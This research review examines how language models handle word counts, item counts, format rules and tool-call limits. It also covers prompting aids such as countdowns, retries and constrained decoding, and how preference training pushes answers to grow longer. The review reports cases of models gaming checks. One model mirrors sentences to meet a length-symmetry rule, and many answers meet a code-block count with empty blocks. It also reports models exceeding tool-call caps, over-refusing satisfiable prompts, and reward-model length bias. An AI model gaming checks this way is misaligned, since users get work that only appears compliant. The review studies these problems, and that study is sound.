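Negative wording doesn't explain all of this. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction, at 50%. A positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 81% to 36% but left Claude Sonnet 4.6's at about 60%. The instructions weren't generally unclear to people, either. All five annotators agreed that the phrasing in the middle column required exactly N words, yet it lowered the average success rate by 12 percentage points.

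When asked for five words with the phrasing in the last column, GPT-5.5 wrote only "Au", although it had answered the plain instruction with "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." Answers of one or two words made up 9% of all answers under this phrasing and 0.5% under the plain one. This increase could account for at most a third of the 30-point drop in the average success rate. With a different phrasing, GPT-4o mini answered a five-word request with "The capital of France is Paris.", an ordinary sentence of six words.

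The models probably didn't miss the limit because they couldn't count to 12, since Claude Haiku 4.5 can count 132 identical letters and Claude Opus 4.8 about as many. It is less clear whether they failed to plan the sentence or favored a natural sentence over one of the right length. The large effect of wording suggests that some of them had ability they didn't use, since a model that succeeds with one phrasing can write a suitable answer to that question.

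### A 3,000-word cap in late 2026

A word limit can also make a model leave out relevant material. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limited models' briefs to 3,000 words. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs were three times as long, and their score against the grading criteria rose from 0.485 to 0.562. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.370 to 0.493.

No model in the counting experiments could count anywhere near 3,000 identical letters, but staying under a cap doesn't require an exact count. A model with only a rough sense of length could leave a margin by aiming for 2,000 words, though a wider margin leaves out more of the relevant material. A model that goes over a cap may therefore have misjudged the length or given the cap less weight than the content.

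Zhang and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to get higher ratings when they had GPT-4o rate the quality of answers from 20 models and told it to disregard length limits. For half the models, the correlation between an answer's actual length and its rating was above 0.6. If developers trained a model with a judge like this and no separate check on length, they would reward it for going over the limit.

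## Item counts, format rules and several limits at once

A request for a 100-word summary often comes with other limits, such as three paragraphs, five bullet points or a word that must appear. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests what happens as such limits accumulate. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint that a program can check. They include exact numbers of words, sentences, paragraphs and bullets, required and forbidden words, tables, acrostics and logic puzzles. Each prompt gave a topic and between 1 and 12 constraints. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, which gave 369,753 checks.

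### One limit at a time

The table shows how often the models met some of the rules, first when each was the only rule in the prompt and then on average over all the loads tested. The last column is explained below.

| Rule | Alone | All loads | Near-miss gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 20 |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Exact number of bullets | 99% | 67% | 3 |
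| Minimum words in every sentence | 98% | 53% | 25 |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% | 50 |
| Required words | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| One forbidden word | 98% | 90% | 10 |

As the counting tests would suggest, the models almost always produced the right number of sentences, paragraphs or bullets when that was the only demand. Nearly all the misses on these counts came when the prompt made other demands as well. Exact word counts were much harder. The models met them in at most about 15% of checks across all loads, even though the targets were only 40 to 60 words.

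The programs also give partial credit. A 48-word answer fails the strict check for a 50-word target but scores about 0.96. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average score and treats the difference as a sign that a model understood a rule but didn't keep to it throughout. Compliance also fell fastest on rules with a large difference as constraints accumulated.

That reading is reasonable for the 48-word answer, but weaker for rules that ordinary text almost satisfies anyway. An essay written without knowing that the letter "m" was banned would still consist mostly of other letters, so a high score needn't show any understanding of the rule. In one part of the benchmark, answers averaged 98% for avoiding a banned letter, although only a third of them avoided it completely.

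### From 41% to 5.7%

With *k* constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate for each constraint was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

Each added constraint therefore multiplies the pass rate by 0.922. Eight constraints add seven to the first, so the formula multiplies the one-constraint pass rate by 0.922^7, or 0.566, which gives 41%. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

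The share of answers that met every constraint fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. For six of the models, the next table gives the pass rate per constraint and the number of constraints at which fewer than half of the model's answers met them all.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Below half from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
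| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 1 |

By three constraints, 12 of the 15 models were succeeding less than half the time. The paper's summary, that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, therefore describes only the best two models, and succeeding half the time is a lenient standard for reliability. Vasileva estimates that most models can handle one or two constraints at a 90% success rate.

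Other researchers have found the same kind of decline, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls it robust and repeatedly replicated. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. Kutomanov's review of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reports that 21% of answers passed a program's check for all ten, while 66% passed when a language model judged them. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore miss much of the decline.

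### Whether constraints fail independently

The observed rate of meeting all eight constraints is 5.7%, about 70 times what Vasileva's explanation of the collapse predicts. Vasileva multiplies the separate chances of meeting each constraint, which assumes that constraints fail independently, but 0.41^8 is less than 0.1%.

Some of the difference comes from averaging over models that perform very differently. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them, and 0.802^8 is 17%. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives practically zero, and averaging the results for all 15 models gives 1.5%.

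The constraints also differ in difficulty, but that alone doesn't explain the rest. Multiplying pass rates of 90% and 10% gives a joint rate of 9%, compared with 25% for two rates of 50%. When sets are chosen at random, such differences never raise the average product. They could raise it only if easy constraints tended to appear in the same prompts. The benchmark's compatibility filter might cause this, since it rejects about 82% of random sets of eight.

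Individual models also meet all their constraints more often than they would if each constraint were met independently. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them on average, which under independence would mean meeting all six about 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus also met all of them at least half the time, compared with a predicted 33%.

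Vasileva's main evidence for near-independence is that failures on pairs of constraints correlate only weakly on average, at 0.067. Most of the strong correlations have an obvious cause. For example, an acrostic on a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both constraints. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, so even weak correlations add up. In a simple statistical model where every pair correlates at 0.067, the chance of passing all eight is about 0.5%, compared with 0.08% if failures were independent.

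A second test in the paper predicts the success rate by multiplying the constraints' average pass rates, then compares this prediction with the actual rate. With one constraint, the actual rate is 26 points higher than predicted, even though there are no other constraints to interact with. The averages evidently combine prompts with few and many constraints, which makes the prediction too low for prompts with few. At eight constraints this distortion is small, but the actual rate is still about 4 points above the prediction, which is most of the 5.7%.

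Successes therefore cluster more than they would if each constraint were met independently. One likely reason is that some failures, such as a refusal or running out of tokens, ruin a whole answer. A model that refuses half of all prompts and meets 82% of the constraints in the rest would average 41%, but it would meet all eight constraints 10% of the time. Vasileva concludes that only better reliability on each constraint can help. If some failures do ruin whole answers, fewer refusals and a higher token limit should help as well.

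Harada and colleagues' results fit better with the assumption that a model follows or misses each instruction independently. Kutomanov reports that in their tests, GPT-4o followed 85% of individual instructions when it had ten. If each instruction were independent, the model would follow all ten in about 20% of answers (0.85^10), which is almost exactly the share that did. Harada and colleagues had chosen compatible instructions and left out some very hard ones.

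Kutomanov's more basic objection to this kind of test is that rules applying to the same text restrict one another, so each added rule makes the task harder as well as longer. A person would also find it harder to write six sentences of at least eight words each within a 50-word limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept code lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when five other style rules were added. A format rule can even make a model worse at the main task. Kutomanov cites a model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93% to 27% when it had to follow a format rule.

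To remove this effect, Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace particular words in a meaningless text, so that each rule affected only its own words. The model could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 if every word needed replacing. This standard is more lenient than requiring a perfect answer, but the result suggests that models fail at five or six rules for some reason other than the number of rules.

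### Output budgets, missing tags and refusals

Most models in Vasileva's test could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer. Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro first fell below half at three constraints in the main test, but at five with a larger budget. For models that reason at length, the main results therefore partly measure whether the reasoning left enough tokens for an answer.

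The models also had to put the final text between answer tags. If the tags were missing, the program checked the whole response, including any working, so a text of exactly 50 words would fail a 50-word requirement if 300 words of planning came before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its answers, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%, compared with at least 90% for the others. Leaving out the tags is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model could write a text of the required length.

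About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. Vasileva attributes these differences to training after pretraining, which is plausible given how much the share varies between developers. She counted these refusals as failures but left out 340 prompts on which Anthropic's safety filter had blocked Claude 4.7 Opus. Counting those as failures too would lower the model's overall success rate from 49.6% to roughly 46%.

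The checkers also made mistakes. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraints, about 10% of reported failures were disputable or wrong. Often the model had obeyed a rule and then added a note that broke it, such as one that used the letter "j" to say that the text had none. Vasileva fixed most of the problems, but the fix that ignores tables and bullet lists when splitting text into sentences applies to six other rules and not to the exact sentence count. Prompts with more constraints more often require a list or table, so miscounting may explain some of the drop from 100% to 54%. It is also unclear whether a bullet list counts as a paragraph.

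Many of the constraints are very unusual. One requires sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards, and another requires each sentence to be longer than the previous two combined. To show that these don't explain the result, Vasileva divided the prompts into thirds by difficulty and found that all three ended up at about 1.5% with 9 to 12 constraints. But a prompt with twelve of the 36 constraint types must include several hard ones, even in the easiest third. The paper gives no separate results for combinations of everyday limits, such as three paragraphs, five bullets and a required word. Those combinations may well be much easier to satisfy.

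### Passing the check by a shortcut

A text can also satisfy the rule about mirrored sentence lengths and still be useless to a reader. For a text of seven sentences, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. It failed because two of the three pairs were off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed matching lengths.

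Shortcuts of this kind were common for some rules. Of the answers that passed the rule requiring a certain number of code blocks, 82% had empty ones. In such cases the model can evidently count the items, but its answer doesn't serve the purpose of the request, and the program doesn't check for that.

### Limits that contradict each other

Vasileva also included 444 prompts that no text could satisfy. Some contain a direct contradiction, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In another 389, the conflict involves many constraints. As expected, no answer passed every check.

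Models mostly resolved direct contradictions the same way. When a prompt required a word that contained a forbidden letter, they kept the word 73 to 100% of the time and avoided the letter 0 to 7% of the time. When a prompt banned digits but also required numbers written in digits, they usually left the digits out. When it asked for alternating short and long sentences that also grew steadily longer, they followed the alternating rule more often, which is closer to normal prose.

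When prompts contained many conflicting constraints, models obeyed a ban on a single word at least 90% of the time but met an exact word count only 2 to 7% of the time. Difficulty, rather than low priority, explains much of this gap, because models rarely met word counts even when all the constraints could be satisfied together. In two of the direct contradictions, models kept the constraint that needed more planning, which Vasileva likens to the sunk-cost effect. Each comparison rests on only three prompts, and she says they need replication.

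When a prompt's constraints contradict each other, pointing this out is usually the most useful response for the user. It earns no credit on the benchmark, which scores each constraint separately. A model that refuses readily will look sensible on these prompts but unhelpful on prompts whose constraints can all be met.

People who write constraints also create contradictions by accident. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add constraints to 200 tasks, then had computer science students check them. The students had to revise 44. One task had required the answer to be a valid JSON object, a structured data format that ends with a bracket, and also to end with a full stop.

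### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three ways of improving the results, each on three models. The first was a prompt telling the model to plan before writing. Two models always planned, and the third did 56% of the time. Planning made no difference compared with a control that had the same token budget. The fitted formulas for *k* constraints are 93.0% × 0.948^(*k* − 1) without a plan and 90.2% × 0.952^(*k* − 1) with one, and both give 64% for eight constraints.

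In the second, the model had to check and revise its own answer. The share of fully successful answers rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek was the weakest of the three and gained the most, perhaps because it had made more mistakes that it could recognise.

The third method generated five answers and counted the prompt as solved if any of them passed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability

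1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts should succeed 86% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of that, even though the five texts were nearly always different.

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally hard. If a model always solves a third of the prompts and never solves the others, its success rate is also 33%, but retries add nothing. The results lie between these extremes, so models must fail some prompts in nearly every attempt. Retries also help only if something can pick out the passing answer, and here the benchmark's own checker did that. With five attempts, Claude 4.6 Opus's success rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

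### Documents with a hundred sections

Models can also miss an item count because they stop writing too soon. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked for documents of 5 to 500 sections and ran each request five times. When asked for a story in 100 chapters, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 on average, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 21, and LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts, wrote 45. Some answers stopped with a polite closing remark, while others skipped from an early section to the last.

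In the longest task, 100 of the 500 sections had to meet extra requirements for a first letter, a keyword and a theme, and no model delivered more than 40 of those 100 correctly. This result doesn't show a failure to count, because none of the requirements involved counting and a model that stops early misses every requirement in the sections it never writes. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

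He and colleagues then changed how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, generated text. Their software blocked the end-of-text token until the last section and made the next heading more likely once a section was long enough. The average story grew from 445 words to 15,651, against a target of about 20,000. The model could already write far more than it had, although the software now kept track of the sections for it. Section numbers in headings already record the count, so the early stopping looks more like a habit of writing short answers than losing count.

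### Numeric limits on the use of tools

Assistants increasingly call tools, such as searches or database lookups, and users or developers may limit how often they do so. *CCTU* tests such limits. Its constraints include caps on rounds, total tool calls and calls to a particular tool, as well as a range for the number of simultaneous calls. Some tasks also limit the length of the final answer, for example to between 15 and 20 words. Each task combines about seven types of constraint, some numeric and others about order, format or content.

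None of the nine models completed more than 20% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. GPT-5.2 did best, at 18%. When models could correct violations the program pointed out, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at about 34%. A task counted as completed only if the answers were also correct, so these figures don't isolate the effect of constraints. Vasileva notes that the 20% ceiling is close to the success rates in her own test, but the two numbers measure different things.

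Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and the resource limit they broke most often was the one on total tool calls. One example limits the model to 20 rounds and a single use of one tool. These models can easily count that far, and each call appears as a separate entry in the transcript.

Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for eventually completing a task by trial and error, which teaches them to ignore how many attempts they make, but the study doesn't test this. A model may also underestimate how many tool calls a task needs and then have to either exceed the limit or give no answer. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 broke limits on particular tools less often but broke the limit on total calls more often, which fits a problem with planning.

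Detailed feedback helped only partly. The program told the model which limit it had broken and, for limits on particular tools, how many calls it had made and how many it was allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, the other models fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 only 19%. Some of those violations concerned content or the order of calls, but for the numeric ones the model had already been given the correct count.

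## What changes when a model may count aloud, check or retry

A written countdown, a word counter or a second attempt leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a model misses a 100-word limit unaided but meets it with a visible count, it must have understood the request and been able to write a suitable text. It either lacked an accurate count or didn't use a procedure that would have given it one. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out ability a model already has without new training. Success with an aid is weaker evidence of the model's own ability when software does more of the task.

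### Counting down in the answer

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to print a number before each word, starting at the target and ending at zero. A five-word answer then looks like this:

(5) Jupiter (4) is (3) the (2) largest (1) planet. (0)

A model can count down the remaining words as it writes, subtracting one from the previous number each time and stopping after zero. It can also see how much room is left, so at (3) it can choose a three-word ending. A program deletes the numbers afterwards.

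The researchers asked models for English text on any topic, with an exact target length between 1 and 1,000 words. The table shows how often the models hit the target.

| Model | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |
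| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |

GPT-4.1 could evidently write coherent text of almost any length up to 1,000 words once it had a count to follow, which is strong evidence that most of its difficulty was in keeping track of the word count. However, the countdown prompt is longer and more emphatic than the plain one, with a worked example and a list of typical mistakes. Xie and Lee didn't test those instructions without the countdown, so some of the gain may come from the extra emphasis.

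Models may also miss length targets partly because they tend to write answers of their usual length. DeepSeek-V3's plain answers missed the target by 147% on average. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so many must have been far too long. On a second test with 175 questions, it missed by only 9%. Those targets were the lengths of other models' answers to the same questions, so they were probably close to what DeepSeek-V3 would have written anyway.

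That second test also shows that the countdown can lower quality. With it, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from 9.7% to 74.9% (the paper's text also gives 96.3%, but two of its tables give the lower figure), while its average score from an AI judge fell from 4.8 to 4.1 out of 10. When GPT-4.1 first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, it hit the target 66.9% of the time and scored 5.3. Of the ten models tested with the countdown, six scored lower and four scored higher.

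A countdown can also fail badly. Qwen3-8B's exact matches rose from 2% to 41% on the 175 questions, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers. The method also uses more tokens. If each marker takes three tokens, one for the number and two for its brackets, a 100-word answer takes about 430 tokens instead of 133.

Xie and Lee explain the gains by arguing that models can barely count. In their test, 11 models counted the words in one- and two-word sentences almost perfectly but were right less than 20% of the time for ten-word sentences. But the prompt asked how many "tokens" the sentence had, and a model could reasonably count punctuation marks and pieces of words as tokens. The earlier list experiments, where models counted 20 items almost perfectly, are a better guide to how well models count.

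Akinfaderin and colleagues had models count upwards instead, numbering each word of a draft and then rewriting it as a paragraph without the numbers. For four of six models, one of their two structured prompts beat the plain ones. With numbered words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error fell to 8.8%, 37.6% below its best result with a plain prompt. The models all summarised the same document. A model can also drop or add words when it rewrites the numbered draft.

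The outside counter described at the start of the report does all the arithmetic for the model. It brought about half of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target. When Xiao and colleagues used the same counter for short biographies, the share rose from 9% to 74%. The count was equally accurate in both tasks, so the remaining misses must have another cause, such as how easily the model can fit the material to the space. On general questions, the counter lowered the quality score for answers with word limits from 8.1 to 7.5, and the model sometimes made the content worse to reach the target.

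### Asking for a different number

Software can also translate the user's limit into one the model handles better. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on video transcripts. The model already wrote exactly eight bullet points 98.8% of the time and exactly eight sentences 84.6% of the time. The next table gives its success rates for other units, counting a summary as a success if its length was within a set tolerance.

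| Method | 150 characters | 50 tokens | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7% | 1% | 84% | 27% |
| Limit converted to words | 52% | 52% | – | – |
| Target adjusted for usual error | – | – | 62% | 50% |
| Best of several summaries | 17% | 2% | 99% | 53% |
| One revision | 19% | 9% | 99% | 57% |
| Best of several revisions | 47% | 27% | 100% | 88% |
| Limit converted, best of several | 84% | 84% | – | – |

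The software converts a character limit to a word limit by dividing it by 6.31, the average number of characters per word in the model's summaries, so a request for 150 characters becomes one for 24 words. When asked directly for 150 characters, the model wrote 269 on average. It could therefore write a summary that short but was poor at estimating how many characters its words contained. A training incentive is a poor explanation, because it is hard to see why training would reward ignoring a limit in characters but respecting the same limit in words.

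Adjusting the target corrects a consistent error. The model averaged 170 words when asked for 200, so the software raised the request to about 250, which nearly doubled the success rate. At 100 words, where the model was already close, its formula raised the request to 113 and made the results worse.

These errors probably came from the model misjudging how much it had written or how much it needed to say, rather than from a simple pull towards its usual length. Without any limit, its summaries averaged 162 words. A pull towards that length would have made summaries requested at 150 words too long, but they averaged 137.

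Retkowski and Waibel also tried beginning the model's answer with a restatement of the limit, which is close to a reminder without any counting. This raised the success rate for 50-word summaries from 76% to 80% and cut the average error from 6.4 words to 3.5. However, the plain requests in the table already include this restatement and still often fail.

None of the methods clearly harmed quality. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the summaries with converted limits better than the plain ones 62% of the time. For most of the other methods, the split was about even.

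### What success in 64 attempts shows

A model that fails once may succeed on another try. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from two small open models on IFEval, a widely used benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was more than 20% higher than the success rate of a single answer. The researchers saw this gap as potential for reinforcement learning, which can make a model produce its occasional passing answers more often.

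Sampling shows that a model can produce a passing answer, but not that it can aim for one. Suppose a model asked for 100 words writes anything from 90 to 110 words, with each length equally likely. Its chance of exactly 100 is 1 in 21, and its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (20/21)^64 ≈ 96%.

This model can control length only to within ten words either way, yet it almost always hits the exact count eventually. Success within 64 attempts is therefore very weak evidence that a model can count. It is better evidence of ability when the constraint is one that a text is unlikely to meet by accident, such as ending with a given phrase.

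When a model gets several attempts, as in Vasileva's test with five, something also has to pick out the answer that passes, and a model is a poor choice for this. Peng and colleagues compared ways of choosing between two answers when the worse one broke only rules on length, format or keywords. Code written for each rule chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 32% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 20% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Random guessing would get half right, so the test presumably counted ties as errors. Models did especially badly on length and keywords.

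### Counting by code and sending the answer back

*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision loop in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered patients' questions from hospital notes. Each answer could have at most 75 words and had to cite sentences in the notes. A program checked each answer, and if it broke a rule, the program named the error and the model tried again.

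The table shows the share of outputs that had passed after each attempt.

| | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| Attempt 2 | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| Attempt 3 | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| Attempt 4 | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| Attempt 5 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports full compliance within five attempts, but its table shows that 1.9% of test outputs still failed after the fifth. The 470 test outputs come from ten runs on the same 47 questions, so they are less varied than outputs from 470 different questions would be.

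Word count caused 95% of the errors on the test questions. In *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the system, Arvan concludes that the model couldn't count to 75. That goes too far, since GPT-5.2 could count more than 100 identical letters. The prompt for the first drafts also left little room for error by asking for 70 to 75 words, and the submitted answers to the development questions averaged 72.7. A model aiming for 60 words would probably have passed far more often, though with less room for the medical details.

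Even with the broken rule identified, the second attempt repaired only 24% of the failures on the test questions. A fresh attempt at a random question succeeded 64% of the time. The failed questions may have been harder, or the model may have stayed too close to its previous answer.

The loop did not fix the style of the answers. According to Arvan, the instructions also asked for plain language, as a clinician would use with a patient. On the 20 development questions, the model's answers were about as long as clinicians' answers but harder to read, at school grade 13.9 instead of 10.7 by a standard formula. The model's answers used longer words and fewer small connecting words. A tight limit encourages such dense prose, but the clinicians wrote more plainly at about the same length.

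Arvan points out that the loop retried every answer over the word limit but never retried one for being hard to read. A program could have checked the reading grade too, though a model can lower that score with short words and choppy sentences without making the text clearer. The paper doesn't compare the style of first attempts with that of retries, so the loop may not have made the writing any worse, but it didn't improve the qualities it didn't check.

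A later version of the system wrote a free answer, rewrote it in a clinician's style and then applied the word limit as a separate step. This lowered the reading grade to 12.5 but took 9.5 times as long. The same models wrote more plainly when they handled one demand at a time, so competing demands seem to explain part of the problem.

Arvan argues that the loop produced the full compliance and that the model's real result is 64.3%. The first attempt is the better measure of the model, although only the final answer matters to a patient. Arvan adds that failure on a simple rule makes the model's work on anything harder suspect. Such a failure is a good reason to check the harder work, but it is weak evidence that the work contains errors, because a model can miscount words and still report a diagnosis correctly.

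### Software that enforces the count

A program can also prevent violations while the model is writing, using a method called constrained decoding. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all others to zero. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) describes this as forcing compliance instead of relying on the model to choose the right format. Developers often use the method for JSON, a format in which square brackets enclose a list and commas separate its items.

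A developer describes the permitted structure in a schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that a schema can include the length of a list. To get exactly five items, the developer sets both the minimum and maximum to five. The software then blocks the closing bracket after the fourth item, so the model has to add another, and blocks the comma after the fifth, so the list has to end.

Constrained decoding works well for structure. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), enforcing the full schema gave better results than enforcing only the general rules of JSON, which beat leaving the model free. In *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that answers will always fit the developer's schema, so there is no need to check or retry them.

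Services differ in which limits they enforce. dottxt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, lists minimum and maximum list lengths among its supported features. In a February 2026 comparison with rivals, it says that Anthropic's developer kit turns unsupported limits into written instructions and checks the answer afterwards, while Google's Gemini ignores them without warning. A competitor's account needs checking against current documentation, but it shows why a limit in a schema may be only another request to the model.

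When software enforces the limit, a correct count is almost no evidence of the model's ability or incentives, because the software does the counting. The model still chooses the content, so a five-item list may have a useless fifth item or omit the most important of eight possible items. This method works less well for word limits, because software can stop a text at the hundredth word but can't make the sentence end there.

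### When written reasoning helps

Reasoning could let a model keep its own count. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) examined a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family as it counted letters in a row of 20. As the model reasoned, its attention moved from letter to letter, then went over the row again. When it answered, it attended partly to the counts it had written down. These are selected examples, and attention alone doesn't prove that the model relied on those counts. Longer rows also required much more reasoning.

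Models don't always use the chance to reason well. When Xie and Lee asked Qwen3-32B for an exact length, it succeeded 0.6% of the time without reasoning and 5.6% with it. Using the countdown without reasoning, it succeeded 83.1% of the time. The model could have written the same countdown in its reasoning, so it seems to have lacked a good procedure more than the ability to carry one out. The reasoning model o4-mini succeeded 41.6% of the time on the plain request.

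Reasoning can make models worse at following constraints overall. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering the prompts in IFEval. Thirteen of 14 models then met fewer constraints. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. In the cases the researchers read, reasoning helped with formats and with rules such as using exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model concentrated on content and exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule.

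Asking a model to reason changes the prompt as well as how the model works out its answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, kept the prompt the same and switched the built-in reasoning of five Qwen3 models on and off. With reasoning on, the share of IFEval prompts for which a model met every constraint fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but the result changed for 10 to 20% of prompts, some for the better and some for the worse.

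Reasoning raised success by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, including word counts and letter frequencies. It lowered success by 8.5 points on rules that a single slip can break, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. Much of that loss came from answers whose length changed, and the loss was only about 2 points among answers of similar length. Reasoning therefore hurts partly because a longer answer gives the model more chances to slip. Success at meeting sentence, paragraph and bullet counts did not change consistently.

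Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly reflects that choice. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, which played no part in the grouping, provide a better test. With reasoning on, they gained 11 to 20 points on the planning constraints and lost 5 to 10 on the others.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three constraints to mathematics problems. Of 23 reasoning models, the best met all the constraints 51% of the time. Models met fewer constraints when they reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers made one small model keep reasoning each time it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met.

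Researchers suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer, so they repeated the constraints just before the answer. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all the constraints rose from 44% to 59%, but the share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%. A reminder gives the model no new ability, so many of the earlier misses must have come from losing track of the instruction.

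## How training shapes answer length

Training may have done little to reward models for using the ability they show when given countdowns and reminders. For length, the likely causes are judges that prefer longer answers and example answers that rarely exceed a certain length.

### How the answer that obeys can lose

Preference training starts from pairs of answers that people or a model have compared. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. By the usual formula, an answer that scores *g* points higher than another should be preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)).

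Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words. Answer A has 97 words, and answer B has 112 because it adds a useful detail. A reward model that gives a lot of weight to detail and little to the limit might score A at 2.0 and B at 2.4, so raters would be expected to prefer B about 60% of the time. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write B, even though it exceeds the limit.

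Training can turn a mild preference like this into a strong habit. It usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by e^(*g*/β). With *g* = 0.4 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 55, so a model that had written the two answers equally often would write B 98% of the time.

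Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed this amplification in *BA-DPO*, using simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with a woman's name. Between two equally good answers, an average annotator would choose the one with the woman's name about 73% of the time. They trained a model on the annotators' choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model. The share of women's names in the model's signatures rose from 50% to 96%.

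Length is an easy target for the same process. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that longer answers tend to get higher ratings in preference data, and that a single score can capture length more easily than a subtle quality such as conciseness.

### Old and new reward models

In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies, and found that scores rose strongly with length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found longer answers accounted for a significant part of the improvement that researchers had credited to reinforcement learning.

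Newer reward models don't all have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where a padded solution can be as correct as a short one. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

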